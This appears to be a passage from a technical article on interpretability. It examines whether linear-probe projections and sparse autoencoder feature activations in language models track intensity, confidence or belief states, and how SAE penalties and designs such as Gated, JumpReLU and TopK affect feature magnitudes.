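| Projection | Probability of "hot", variance 0.25 | Probability of "hot", variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
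| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.9997 | 0.88 |

The larger variance could come from a more varied collection of texts, even if the network has not changed. The score depends on how well the probe's training groups separate.

The probe's output is also the same under both readings. If the network encodes intensity, a lukewarm bath might have a projection of 0.5, for which the probe outputs 0.98. If the network encodes confidence on a linear scale from −1 for "certainly cold" to +1 for "certainly hot", a projection of 0.5 means that the network assigns a 75% probability to "hot", and the probe again outputs 0.98. The raw projection is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them either. The 0.98 can still be correct as a frequency, meaning that in a similar collection, 98% of texts with that projection would come from the hot group.

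### Belief states

Stronger evidence that projection size can encode confidence comes from experiments in which the label is itself a probability. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on tokens from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each step, with fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the tokens can work out how likely each hidden state is, and this set of probabilities is called the belief state.

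One of their example processes emits a 0, a 1 and a random digit, in that order, forever. Its three hidden states are "0 comes next", "1 comes next" and "a random digit comes next". To update a belief, the observer multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state emits the observed token, moves the result to the state that follows, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Tokens seen | 0 comes next | 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Chance that the next token is 1 |
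|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the distance from each edge gives the probability of the state at the opposite corner. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the activations to these points. The process is always in exactly one hidden state, and no state comes in degrees, so a point halfway between two corners can't represent a moderate amount of anything. The setup therefore rules out the intensity reading, which a classifier for "hot" can't do.

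For a process called Mess3, the correct beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle, and a two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional activations closely reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which activation, the regression put every point near the center.

The Mess3 result can't show whether the network stores beliefs or only next-token probabilities, because each is a linear function of the other. A second process separates the two, since many of its 36 belief states predict the same next token. There, distances between activations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. But no single layer contained the full geometry, so the researchers had to join the activations of all layers. The processes had at most five hidden states, and the researchers didn't test whether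 the networks use the beliefs.

### Belief states in language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to infer each process from the prompt. Linear probes predicted the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

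These figures partly reflect how much a linear probe can extract from any sequence. In three of the four families of processes, activations from sequences of independent letters also gave a surprisingly high R². The comparison with next-token probabilities is more informative. In two families, activations predicted beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities or their logarithms did. In the other two, the results were mixed or inconclusive.

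The researchers also replaced the activations at the last ten positions with activations for a different belief. In the later layers, this moved the models' predictions close to what the new belief implies, while inserting random beliefs did not. However, next-token probabilities are a linear function of beliefs, so the intervention may have worked by changing only the part of the representation that determines those probabilities.

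Ordinary text has no known hidden states to compare with. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added them by steering a language model along one of eight SAE directions at each token as it wrote ordinary text. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one usually stayed the same but occasionally moved to a neighbor. A small transformer trained on this text had activations that predicted the correct probabilities of the eight states with an R² of 0.49. Another, trained on text where the active direction could jump to any of the others, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognizing the current state from recent text, and only a little from learning how the states follow one another.

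In the same activations, the averages for the eight states also lay partly on a ring, in the order in which the states follow each other. A position between two neighboring averages could reflect doubt about which state is active. Researchers who find a circle or a triangle in activations therefore have to establish whether it reflects the order of the states or uncertainty about which one is active.

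In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of SAE features whose combined activations fill a triangle or a similar shape. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. Levinson calls this preliminary evidence of beliefs. One of the two groups that passed both versions of the test seems to concern sentence complexity. Complexity comes in degrees, so a point in the middle could represent a moderately complex sentence rather than uncertainty about whether the sentence is simple or complex.

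Emotions raise the same problem. *Stories in Space* (2026) defines a model's belief at each point in a story as a probability distribution over happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. A character can be slightly angry, or angry and sad at once. A value of 0.5 for anger could therefore mean that the character is as likely to be angry as not, or that the character is definitely angry but only mildly.

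### Directions for truth and correctness

Whether a statement is true doesn't come in degrees in this way, so a direction for truth or correctness looks like a natural measure of confidence. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took activations from just after a model had read a question and before it answered. They subtracted the average for questions it got wrong from the average for questions it got right. They then measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question from the "right" group has a higher projection than one from the "wrong" group. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for a direction learned from trivia questions:

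| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The direction generalizes across several topics but fails on multi-step mathematics problems. AUROC depends only on the order of the projections, so squaring or stretching positive scores wouldn't change it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues say they don't convert the score into a probability.

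They still interpret the direction as confidence, partly because questions that a model answered with "I don't know" had even lower projections than those it got wrong. That is reasonable evidence, although "I don't know" was counted as a wrong answer when the direction was trained, which may have lowered those projections. In one model, the correct answers with the highest projections included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, so the projection could partly measure how famous the person is. Fame and confidence usually go together, but questions about obscure details of famous people, such as Einstein's shoe size, would distinguish them.

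A probe's probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that 80% of the statements it rates 80% likely to be true are true. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on answers to questions, using Llama-3.1-8B. The best-calibrated probe used a separately fitted curve to convert its projection into a probability. The curve sets how fast the probability rises with the projection, which is the difference between 8x and 2x in the earlier example, so calibration depends partly on the conversion. With some probes, adding worked examples to the prompt made classification more accurate but calibration worse, possibly because the probes became overconfident.

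The probabilities still had practical value. Of Llama's answers to a set of trivia questions, 55% were correct. The probe rated 80% of all the answers as more likely true than false, and 64% of those were correct, which implies that about 20% of the rest were correct.

Truth probes can also fail badly when a statement contains "not". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes trained on affirmative statements didn't transfer to negated ones on any of six topics in Llama-2-7B, but did transfer on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The test was lenient, since anything above chance counted as success. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes were almost perfect on simple statements from layer 4 onward, yet in layers 4 to 10 they rated nearly every true negated statement below the false ones. In those layers, the projection may track whether two things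 belong together, such as Paris and France, whatever the sentence says about them. If so, a large projection there can't be read as confidence that the statement is true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

### The model's own confidence

A direction trained on correct answers doesn't necessarily track how sure the model is, because a model can be confidently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) makes this point about questions that invite common misconceptions. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), a direction built from fifty labeled examples separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, well above that of the model's log-probabilities. So this projection doesn't simply reproduce the probability that the model gives its answer. Output probabilities also depend on the neurons that regulate confidence through the final normalization.

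*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found the opposite pattern. Activations predicted the model's stated confidence (R² = 0.39) and a separate calibrated measure of its confidence (R² = 0.58), but they separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. Each kind of confidence was still mostly predictable after controlling for the other, so "the model's confidence" isn't a single quantity either. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly finds that activations predict variation in stated confidence that the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens don't explain.

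Ambiguity and difficulty are further complications because both can lower confidence. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) uses a direction for ambiguity to improve confidence estimates, but doesn't compare it with directions for uncertainty or difficulty. All these studies concern truth or certainty itself, so they provide little evidence about a warmth direction.

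### Crossing degree with evidence

To separate the readings, an experiment has to vary the degree of warmth independently of the strength of the evidence. Suppose "lukewarm" has an intensity of 0.3 and "boiling" 1.0, and the network's confidence that the water is warm is 0.9 after "certainly" and 0.5 after "possibly". The readings then predict different projections.

| Description of the water | Intensity | Confidence | Confidence × intensity |
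|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly lukewarm | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Possibly lukewarm | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Certainly boiling | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Possibly boiling | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

"Certainly lukewarm" scores higher than "possibly boiling" if the projection measures confidence, and lower if it measures intensity. It also scores lower if the projection measures the product of the two, so this pair can't distinguish the product from intensity alone. All four cases are necessary because, under the product, changing "possibly" to "certainly" adds 0.40 for boiling water but only 0.12 for lukewarm water, while under pure intensity it adds nothing.

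Water that is "possibly boiling" is probably at least hot, so the hedge may barely reduce the network's confidence that it is warm. A sentence that states the alternative would work better, such as "The bath is either boiling or ice-cold, and nobody has checked." "Certainly" can also work as an intensifier, so some versions should vary the evidence without such words, for example by describing a reliable or a broken thermometer. The network could also represent the speaker's uncertainty without being uncertain itself. Ambiguous sentences, like the one about the boiling boardroom, are a useful second test because the doubt there is about what the text means.

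If every hot example in the probe's training data is also unambiguous, the probe's direction may combine degree and certainty even when the network stores them separately.

A brief search found no study that crosses degree with evidence in this way. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) come closest in *The Shape of Beliefs*, which uses numbers instead of temperatures. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of integers drawn from a bell curve and varied the curve's mean and spread. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the bell curve. Changing the mean moved the activations along one curved path, and changing the spread moved them along another, roughly perpendicular to the first.

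Adding the shifts measured separately for the mean and the spread didn't accurately predict the activations when both were new. When the researchers pushed activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 toward 700, the model's predictions also became more spread out along the way. A projection onto that line therefore can't measure only the mean. If warmth and certainty interact in the same way, a direction that measures degree in clear sentences may not measure it in doubtful ones.

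But data with different spreads can be equally strong evidence about the mean. Ten numbers with a standard deviation of 20 determine the mean about as precisely as 1,000 numbers with a standard deviation of 200, since the standard error is about 6.3 in both cases. A closer test would keep the spread fixed and vary the mean and the length of the list. It could also be adapted to test the suggestion that the length of a projection measures confidence in a character count. One result from the study already suggests that the model's uncertainty changes. When the mean of the list jumped from 300 to 700 with no change in the spread of the data, the model's average prediction moved quickly, but its predictions became more spread out and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again.

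## What the activation level of a sparse autoencoder feature tracks

An SAE feature's activation is zero on most tokens and, unlike a probe's score, doesn't depend on a set of labeled texts. Researchers can therefore collect the tokens where a feature is active and see how the texts change as the activation rises from just above zero to its maximum.

### How an SAE computes a feature activation

Each SAE feature has a reading vector e in the encoder, a writing vector d in the decoder, and a constant b. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes

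f(x) = max(0, e · x + b)

The decoder then rebuilds x by adding up f(x)d over all the features, plus a constant vector. Training minimizes the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives every d a length of 1, so f(x) is the feature activation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) lets the lengths vary and defines the feature activation as f(x) times the length of d. If the lengths varied and the penalty used f(x) alone, the SAE could avoid the penalty by making f(x) small and d long.

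The projection onto the feature's direction is x · d, where d has length 1. It differs from the feature activation because e and d can point in different directions, and because the activation also includes the constant b and a cutoff at zero. Suppose coffee has the direction (1, 0) and tea has (0.6, 0.8), with a dot product of 0.6. The encoder computes the coffee activation with e = (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the tea direction, and b = −0.1.

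| Content | Activation vector | Projection on coffee | Coffee feature activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee at 2 | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Tea at 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 0 |
| Coffee and tea at 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Coffee at 0.1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |

The projection is 1.2 for a text that is only about tea, but the feature activation is correctly zero. The activation also becomes zero when the feature's concept is present but very weak, as in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues.

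The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained has 34 million features, far more than the model has dimensions, so the encoder can't cancel every overlap between them. Some readings caused by overlap will exceed the cutoff, and most of those will be small.

### The share of on-topic text at each level

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer. One feature is active mostly on Arabic script, which is easy to identify because it has its own character codes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. It made up 25% of the tokens on which the feature was barely active and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5.

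This share is the feature's specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so the weakest activations are informative. But the rise to 98% doesn't show that the activation measures the network's confidence. In this invented example, 1,000 of a million tokens are on topic, and their activations are spread evenly from 0 to 10 for reasons unrelated to certainty.

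| Activation | On-topic tokens | Off-topic tokens | Share on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| 1 to 5 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| Above 5 | 500 | 10 | 98% |

The share of genuine readings rises with activation level because stray readings are usually small. Off-topic tokens are so common that weak stray readings on just 0.03% of them outnumber the weak genuine ones. Like a probe's probability, the share is a property of the collection of texts being measured.

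Templeton and colleagues studied four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, across their whole range of activation. They had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the highlighted text). Opus judged all the strong activations highly consistent with the feature's description. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones also included similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. The researchers chose these features because they were easy to interpret, so the result may not hold for typical ones.

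The scores in between are ambiguous. For example, a score of 2 can mean that the feature is loosely related to the highlighted words or related to words nearby. So a lower average score at weak activations could reflect either a looser match in meaning or a match a few words away.

### Noise, milder cases or another meaning

Weak activations could be noise, milder instances of the concept, or signs of a different concept. There is some evidence for noise and for a different concept, but little for milder instances.

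Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's activation range into 11 equal intervals, and one of them scored examples from each interval without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. Examples from weak intervals fitted the overall interpretation less well than those from strong ones. The researchers suggest that a feature's direction may be at a slight angle to the ideal one. If the angle were 20 degrees, the feature's activation would be 0.94 times the intended concept's value plus 0.34 times the value of some other concept. A text with 0 of the intended concept and 2 of the other would give 0.68, and a text with 8 and 2 would give 8.2. Strong activations would seem to track only the intended concept, while weak ones would include many texts about the other concept. The Hebrew feature may be an example, since it is weakly active on other languages with non-Latin scripts.

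Some of the apparent noise comes from the test. Bricken and colleagues also studied a feature for DNA sequences, and they checked it with a formula that recognized only strings of the letters A, T, C and G. When the feature was weakly active, the formula often found no DNA. But when the researchers read a sample of these disagreements, all but two were DNA. The formula had missed sequences with spaces between the triplets, for example.

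These concepts are poor tests of intensity, because a token can't be slightly in Arabic script. Coffee and sadness are somewhat better. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) applied the 0-to-3 categories to a coffee feature in Llama 3.1 8B, using an open set of SAEs and several sentences per category. Both the maximum and the average nonzero activation rose from each category to the next. A typical sentence in category 2 mentions a macchiato, and one in category 3 mentions a cappuccino in a coffeehouse. A macchiato isn't a milder case of coffee, and the word is clear evidence of coffee to a network that has learned it. The activation level seems to track how close the wording is to the word "coffee". In a longer passage about a café, the feature was inactive on "ristretto" and "crema".

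The sadness feature is more direct evidence that activation level does not track intensity. It was strongly active on "regret", "grief" and "sorrow" and more weakly active on "mourning" and "ache", though mourning is hardly milder than regret. This comes from one short text, so it only suggests that the level tracks similarity to typical examples of sadness. A proper test of intensity would compare phrases such as "a little sad" and "desperately sad".

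### How much weak activations affect the output

In a one-layer transformer, a feature's effect on the logits is proportional to its activation, apart from the rescaling by the normalization layer. An activation of 0.5 therefore moves the logits about a tenth as much as an activation of 5. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero on texts where it was active at two levels, one about half the other. This hurt the prediction of Arabic tokens at both levels, but more at the higher one. They add that there are plausible arguments, but no proof, that larger activations have larger effects in deeper models.

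Weak activations can add up to a large share of a feature's total activation. If a feature has an activation of 0.5 on 900 tokens and 8 on 100 others, the weak activations supply 450 of the total 1,250, or 36%. For the Arabic feature, most of the total came from text in Arabic script, so the off-topic activations matter less than you would expect from their number. SAE researchers have also reported informally that removing weak activations raises a model's loss, though less than removing strong ones does.

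A broader measure is how well the model works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. In the one-layer model, the reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to lowering the loss. That figure includes the effect of feature activations of every size, so a researcher who understands only the strong ones understands less than 79% of the MLP's contribution.

### When a feature stays inactive

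A feature's sensitivity, which specificity doesn't measure, is how likely the feature is to be active when its concept is present. The Arabic feature was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", but another Arabic-script feature was active in exactly those places. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature that is active mostly on apostrophes, especially at high activations, but not on all apostrophes. Two other features are active on those in "we'll" and "don't".

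In July 2024, Anthropic tested the sensitivity of the features from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. Anthropic asked the model to consider how often the snippet mentioned the concept and how central the concept was to its meaning, so the rating measures salience more than degree. In an earlier trial, different versions of Claude largely agreed on the ratings. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to test, so the test covered brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions.

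All three features were inactive on most snippets rated 9 or 10. A passage about why nerve fibers fail to grow through scar tissue got a 10 for brain science, but the brain science feature had an activation of zero on every token. The best feature for tourist attractions was a different one, which is active on descriptions of their history. It was active in every snippet rated 9 or higher but inactive in some with lower ratings. The researchers conclude that several features may share a broad concept, but could not explain all the gaps this way.

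Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found much higher sensitivity with a different test. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature, asked it to write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the average share was 92% to 94% with 65,000 features and 85% to 87% with a million. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores in one of the largest SAEs, 82 responded to half the new texts or fewer. Human judges couldn't distinguish 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature from real texts that activated it. The figure was 83% when they judged other real activating texts, so bad imitations explain few of the failures.

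The two results are compatible. Anthropic tested features against broad descriptions such as "transit infrastructure", while Tian and colleagues tested them against texts like each feature's own examples, two thirds of which were the strongest-activating ones available. A feature can respond reliably to one narrow kind of text about transit and ignore the rest. The newer test also excluded rare features and those that needed a long context, which removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs. It counted any activation above zero as a success, so it doesn't show whether the new texts produced the same activation level.

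### Absorption

A general feature can also be inactive because a more specific one activates in its place. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this absorption and attributes it to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). Since "short" starts with S, its activation vector is the sum, (1, 1). An SAE with a separate feature for each part would give both an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. It could instead give the "short" feature the direction (0.71, 0.71) and an activation of 1.41, leaving the "starts with S" feature inactive. The reconstruction is the same, but the penalty falls to 1.41.

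For this to work, the "starts with S" feature must be inactive on "short". The reading vector (1, −1) achieves this, since it gives 1 for other words that start with S and 0 for "short". The plain projection of "short" onto the "starts with S" direction is still 1, so the network represents the first letter at full size even though the feature activation is zero.

Chanin and colleagues produced this pattern in a toy SAE by making one feature occur only together with another, and then found it in Gemma 2 2B. A feature that was active on most tokens starting with S was inactive on "short", although a linear probe could still read the first letter. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had only about a fifth of the general feature's cosine with the probe, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.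 After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature's direction, deleting the feature no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive, but absorption could also be partial. In the toy example, a reading vector of (1, −0.7) would give "starts with S" an activation of 0.3 on "short", and the "short" feature would supply the other 0.7. A weak activation can therefore mean the SAE has split a full-sized value between two features.

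### Comparing levels between features and tokens

Knowing that a feature is active can be as uninformative as knowing that it is inactive. Ronge and colleagues found features in Llama 3.1 that are active on over 90% of tokens, including one automatically labeled "climate change" that is active on 97%. For such a feature, only the activation level could carry information about the topic. Levels also aren't comparable between layers, since the coffee features tended to have larger activations in later layers.

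The first token can distort feature levels as well as average projections. A feature for monetary values had an activation of 156 on the special token that opens every text. The researchers report that activations on this token can be orders of magnitude above those on ordinary tokens. Many tools express a feature's level as a fraction of its maximum. If the highest activation on ordinary text were 3, a sentence entirely about money would score at most 0.02 on that scale, unless the researcher excluded the opening token when calculating the maximum.

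## Why sparse autoencoders underestimate magnitude

The activation level of an SAE feature also depends on the SAE's training. Early SAEs used an L1 penalty, which sets most activations to zero but also lowers the ones that remain. Researchers call this effect shrinkage.

### What the penalty subtracts

Suppose an activation vector contains one feature, with a direction of length 1 and a true value of a. The SAE already has the right direction and only needs to choose the feature activation f. Its loss is

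(a − f)² + λf

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of this loss is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero when

f = a − λ/2

If a is below λ/2, this formula gives a negative number, so the best allowed value is zero. Shrinkage occurs because lowering f slightly below a barely increases the squared error but reduces the penalty in proportion. The encoder can subtract λ/2 from every reading by learning a negative constant b.

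With λ = 0.4, the penalty subtracts 0.2:

| True value | Feature activation | Activation × 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The true values 1.0 and 0.3 have a ratio of about 3.3, but their activations have a ratio of 8. Multiplying every activation by the same number can't correct this, because the ratio stays at 8. Adding 0.2 to each nonzero activation would recover both values, but it couldn't recover the 0.15, because every true value up to 0.2 has an activation of zero.

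Within a single feature, shrinkage preserves the order of the nonzero activations and the differences between them. It distorts their ratios, including activations that a tool shows as a fraction of the maximum. For example, if shrinkage subtracts 0.2, true values of 0.3 and 1.0 become 0.1 and 0.8, so the smaller value drops from 30% of the maximum to 12.5%.

### When features overlap

If two overlapping features are active together, the penalty no longer subtracts a constant. Let c be the cosine between their directions. As long as both stay active, the best activation for each is λ/(2(1 + c)) below its true value. With λ = 0.4 and a true value of 1.0, this gives:

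| Other active feature | Feature activation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| One with c = 0.5 | 0.87 |
| One with c = −0.5 | 0.60 |

When the cosine between the two directions is positive, the shortfalls add up to a larger error, so the best solution shrinks the activations less. When it is negative, the shortfalls partly cancel, so the best solution shrinks them more. The same true value can therefore produce different activations in different texts, and no constant correction works for all of them.

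A strong feature can also absorb a weak one. If the true values are 1.0 and 0.1 and the cosine is 0.6, the weaker activation drops to zero and the stronger one is 0.86 instead of 0.80. All these figures assume that the directions are fixed and correct, but training can change the directions too.

### Shrinkage in a small language model

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the constant subtraction and tested for it in the six-layer model Pythia-70m. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on each layer's output. On average, the reconstructions were 84 to 89% as long as the original activations in the first five layers, and 99.5% as long in the last.

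Some of that gap would exist even without shrinkage, because a reconstruction that misses part of an activation is usually shorter than the activation. To reduce shrinkage, the researchers froze the encoder, gave each feature its own multiplier, and trained the multipliers and the decoder without the penalty. The ratios in the first five layers rose to between 92 and 98%, so the penalty probably caused at least part of the gap.

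This retraining lowered the squared error by 9%. It also recovered 24% of the increase in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) that occurs when the language model runs on reconstructions. With only the multipliers, the figures were 6% and 16%. Most of the error remained, but a multiplier is only a partial fix, because a feature with true values of 1.0 and 0.3 would need a different multiplier for each value. Retraining the encoder didn't solve the problem either, because far more features became active.

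Weak features needed larger multipliers, as the formula predicts. The correlation between the logarithm of a feature's strength and its multiplier was −0.71. Frequent features also needed larger multipliers, with a correlation of 0.79, although the formula predicts that frequency makes no difference. The formula leaves out overlap between features, which might partly explain this mismatch.

Wright and Sharkey connect shrinkage to the Lasso, a regression method that adds an L1 penalty on the weights. The penalty sets many weights to zero and shrinks the rest. Encoding a token with an SAE is a similar problem, with the decoder's directions as the predictors and the feature activations as the weights. Statisticians have long known about this shrinkage bias, and one remedy is to select the predictors with the Lasso and then refit their weights without the penalty.

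Removing the penalty may not remove every underestimate. Noise in a predictor lowers the slope that a regression fits, an effect called regression dilution. If a feature's reading has a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the best slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Wright and Sharkey expect this to affect rare features most, because a larger share of their activations comes from accidental overlap.

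### Gated SAEs

A standard encoder uses one number to decide whether a feature is active and how active it is. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the two decisions. Their encoder computes two readings for each feature:

1. The gate computes w · x + b₁, and the feature is active only if the result is positive.
2. The magnitude path computes s(w · x) + b₂, which becomes the feature activation if the gate is open and the result is positive.

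Both paths use the same reading vector w, but each adds its own constant, b₁ for the gate and b₂ for the magnitude, and s is a learned scale. Suppose s = 1, b₁ = −0.2 and b₂ = 0. A true value of 1.0 gives a gate reading of 0.8, which opens the gate, and the output is 1.0. A true value of 0.3 also opens the gate and is output as 0.3, while a true value of 0.15 leaves the gate closed and is output as zero.

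The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. An on–off decision provides no gradient for training, so the penalty acts on the positive part of the gate's value before thresholding. These positive values must also reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder, which prevents the gate from satisfying the penalty by closing everywhere. Each training step takes 50% more computation. The design removes the penalty's direct pressure on magnitudes, but the penalty still influences which features are active.

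The researchers measured shrinkage with γ, the number that all the reconstructions should be divided by to minimize the squared error. A γ of 0.8 means that the reconstructions should be 25% longer. If the reconstructions are merely incomplete, γ can still equal 1, whereas the ratio of their lengths to those of the original activations would be below 1.

For Gated SAEs on a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B, γ was about 1. For standard SAEs, it was below 1 and fell as the penalty increased. In Gemma-7B, γ ranged from 0.72 to 0.89 for standard SAEs with over 90% of their features in use. In a few other runs, γ was well above 1, as high as 2.18, but very few features were in use, so training had probably gone wrong.

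An SAE can have a γ of 1 even if its individual features have the wrong magnitudes. Dividing a shrunken SAE's output by its γ would make the new γ exactly 1, but activations of 0.8 and 0.1 would still differ by a factor of 8.

At many sites, Gated SAEs needed only half as many active features as standard SAEs to preserve the language model's performance equally well. Freezing a standard SAE's directions and learning only a new scale and constant for each feature removed the shrinkage but left most of the performance gap. The L1 penalty therefore also seems to make the learned directions worse, which correcting the magnitudes afterward cannot fix.

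### JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK

A Gated SAE with shared reading vectors is equivalent to an SAE that outputs the reading z if it exceeds a threshold θ and zero otherwise. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with this rule, called JumpReLU, and replaced the L1 penalty with a penalty of λ for each active feature. For a single feature with true value a, keeping the value adds λ to the loss and dropping it adds a² in squared error, so the best solution keeps values above √λ at full size and drops the rest.

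A threshold also solves a problem that would exist even without an L1 penalty. A standard encoder, like the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, can remove stray readings caused by overlapping directions only by subtracting a constant from every reading, which shrinks the genuine ones too. A threshold removes the stray readings without changing the larger ones.

However, the threshold leaves a gap in the scale. With θ = 0.2, a feature activation can be zero or above 0.2, but nothing in between, so a concept that strengthens gradually would seem to appear suddenly. The threshold is also harder to train. A tiny change in θ usually has no effect on a given token, so the researchers estimate its average effect from readings within a narrow window around θ. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also had more features active on over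 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. In the JumpReLU SAEs, these features tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of an SAE with 131,000 features.

TopK has no penalty at all. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, kept the k largest readings for each token, set the others to zero, and trained only on the squared error. For a token with four perpendicular features, the designs give:

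| True value | L1 penalty, λ = 0.4 | JumpReLU, θ = 0.2 | TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TopK removes the pressure to shrink magnitudes, but whether it keeps a feature's value depends on the other features' values. The value of 0.25 becomes zero here, but it would be kept on a token where it was the second largest. TopK also keeps the same number of values for every token, however many features the token contains. Features that are repeatedly set to zero stop learning, and Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could become permanently inactive. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features, partly by training inactive features to reconstruct what the active ones had missed.

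BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens rather than to each token separately. With 1,000 tokens and k = 50, it keeps the 50,000 largest readings in the batch, so one token might have 80 active features and another 20. The drawback is that whether a feature is active during training depends partly on the other tokens in the batch. After training, a fixed threshold usually replaces this batch-wide selection.

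### Refitting the magnitudes

Gao and colleagues also proposed a direct test for shrinkage. Researchers record which features an SAE activates on each input, keep that set of features and the decoder fixed, and adjust only the magnitudes to minimize the squared error. If a penalty has pushed the magnitudes down, refitting should raise them.

Bal (2026), an independent researcher, repeated this test on synthetic data in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions. Each feature was zero 95% of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on the network's activations and refitted the magnitudes on 5,000 new activations.

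| SAE | Average number of active features | Reduction in squared error | Average change in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The rise of nearly a quarter is clear evidence of shrinkage in the L1 SAE. Bal presents the toy setting as the easy case, and the effect may be much larger or smaller in a language model, where the features are unknown and far more numerous.

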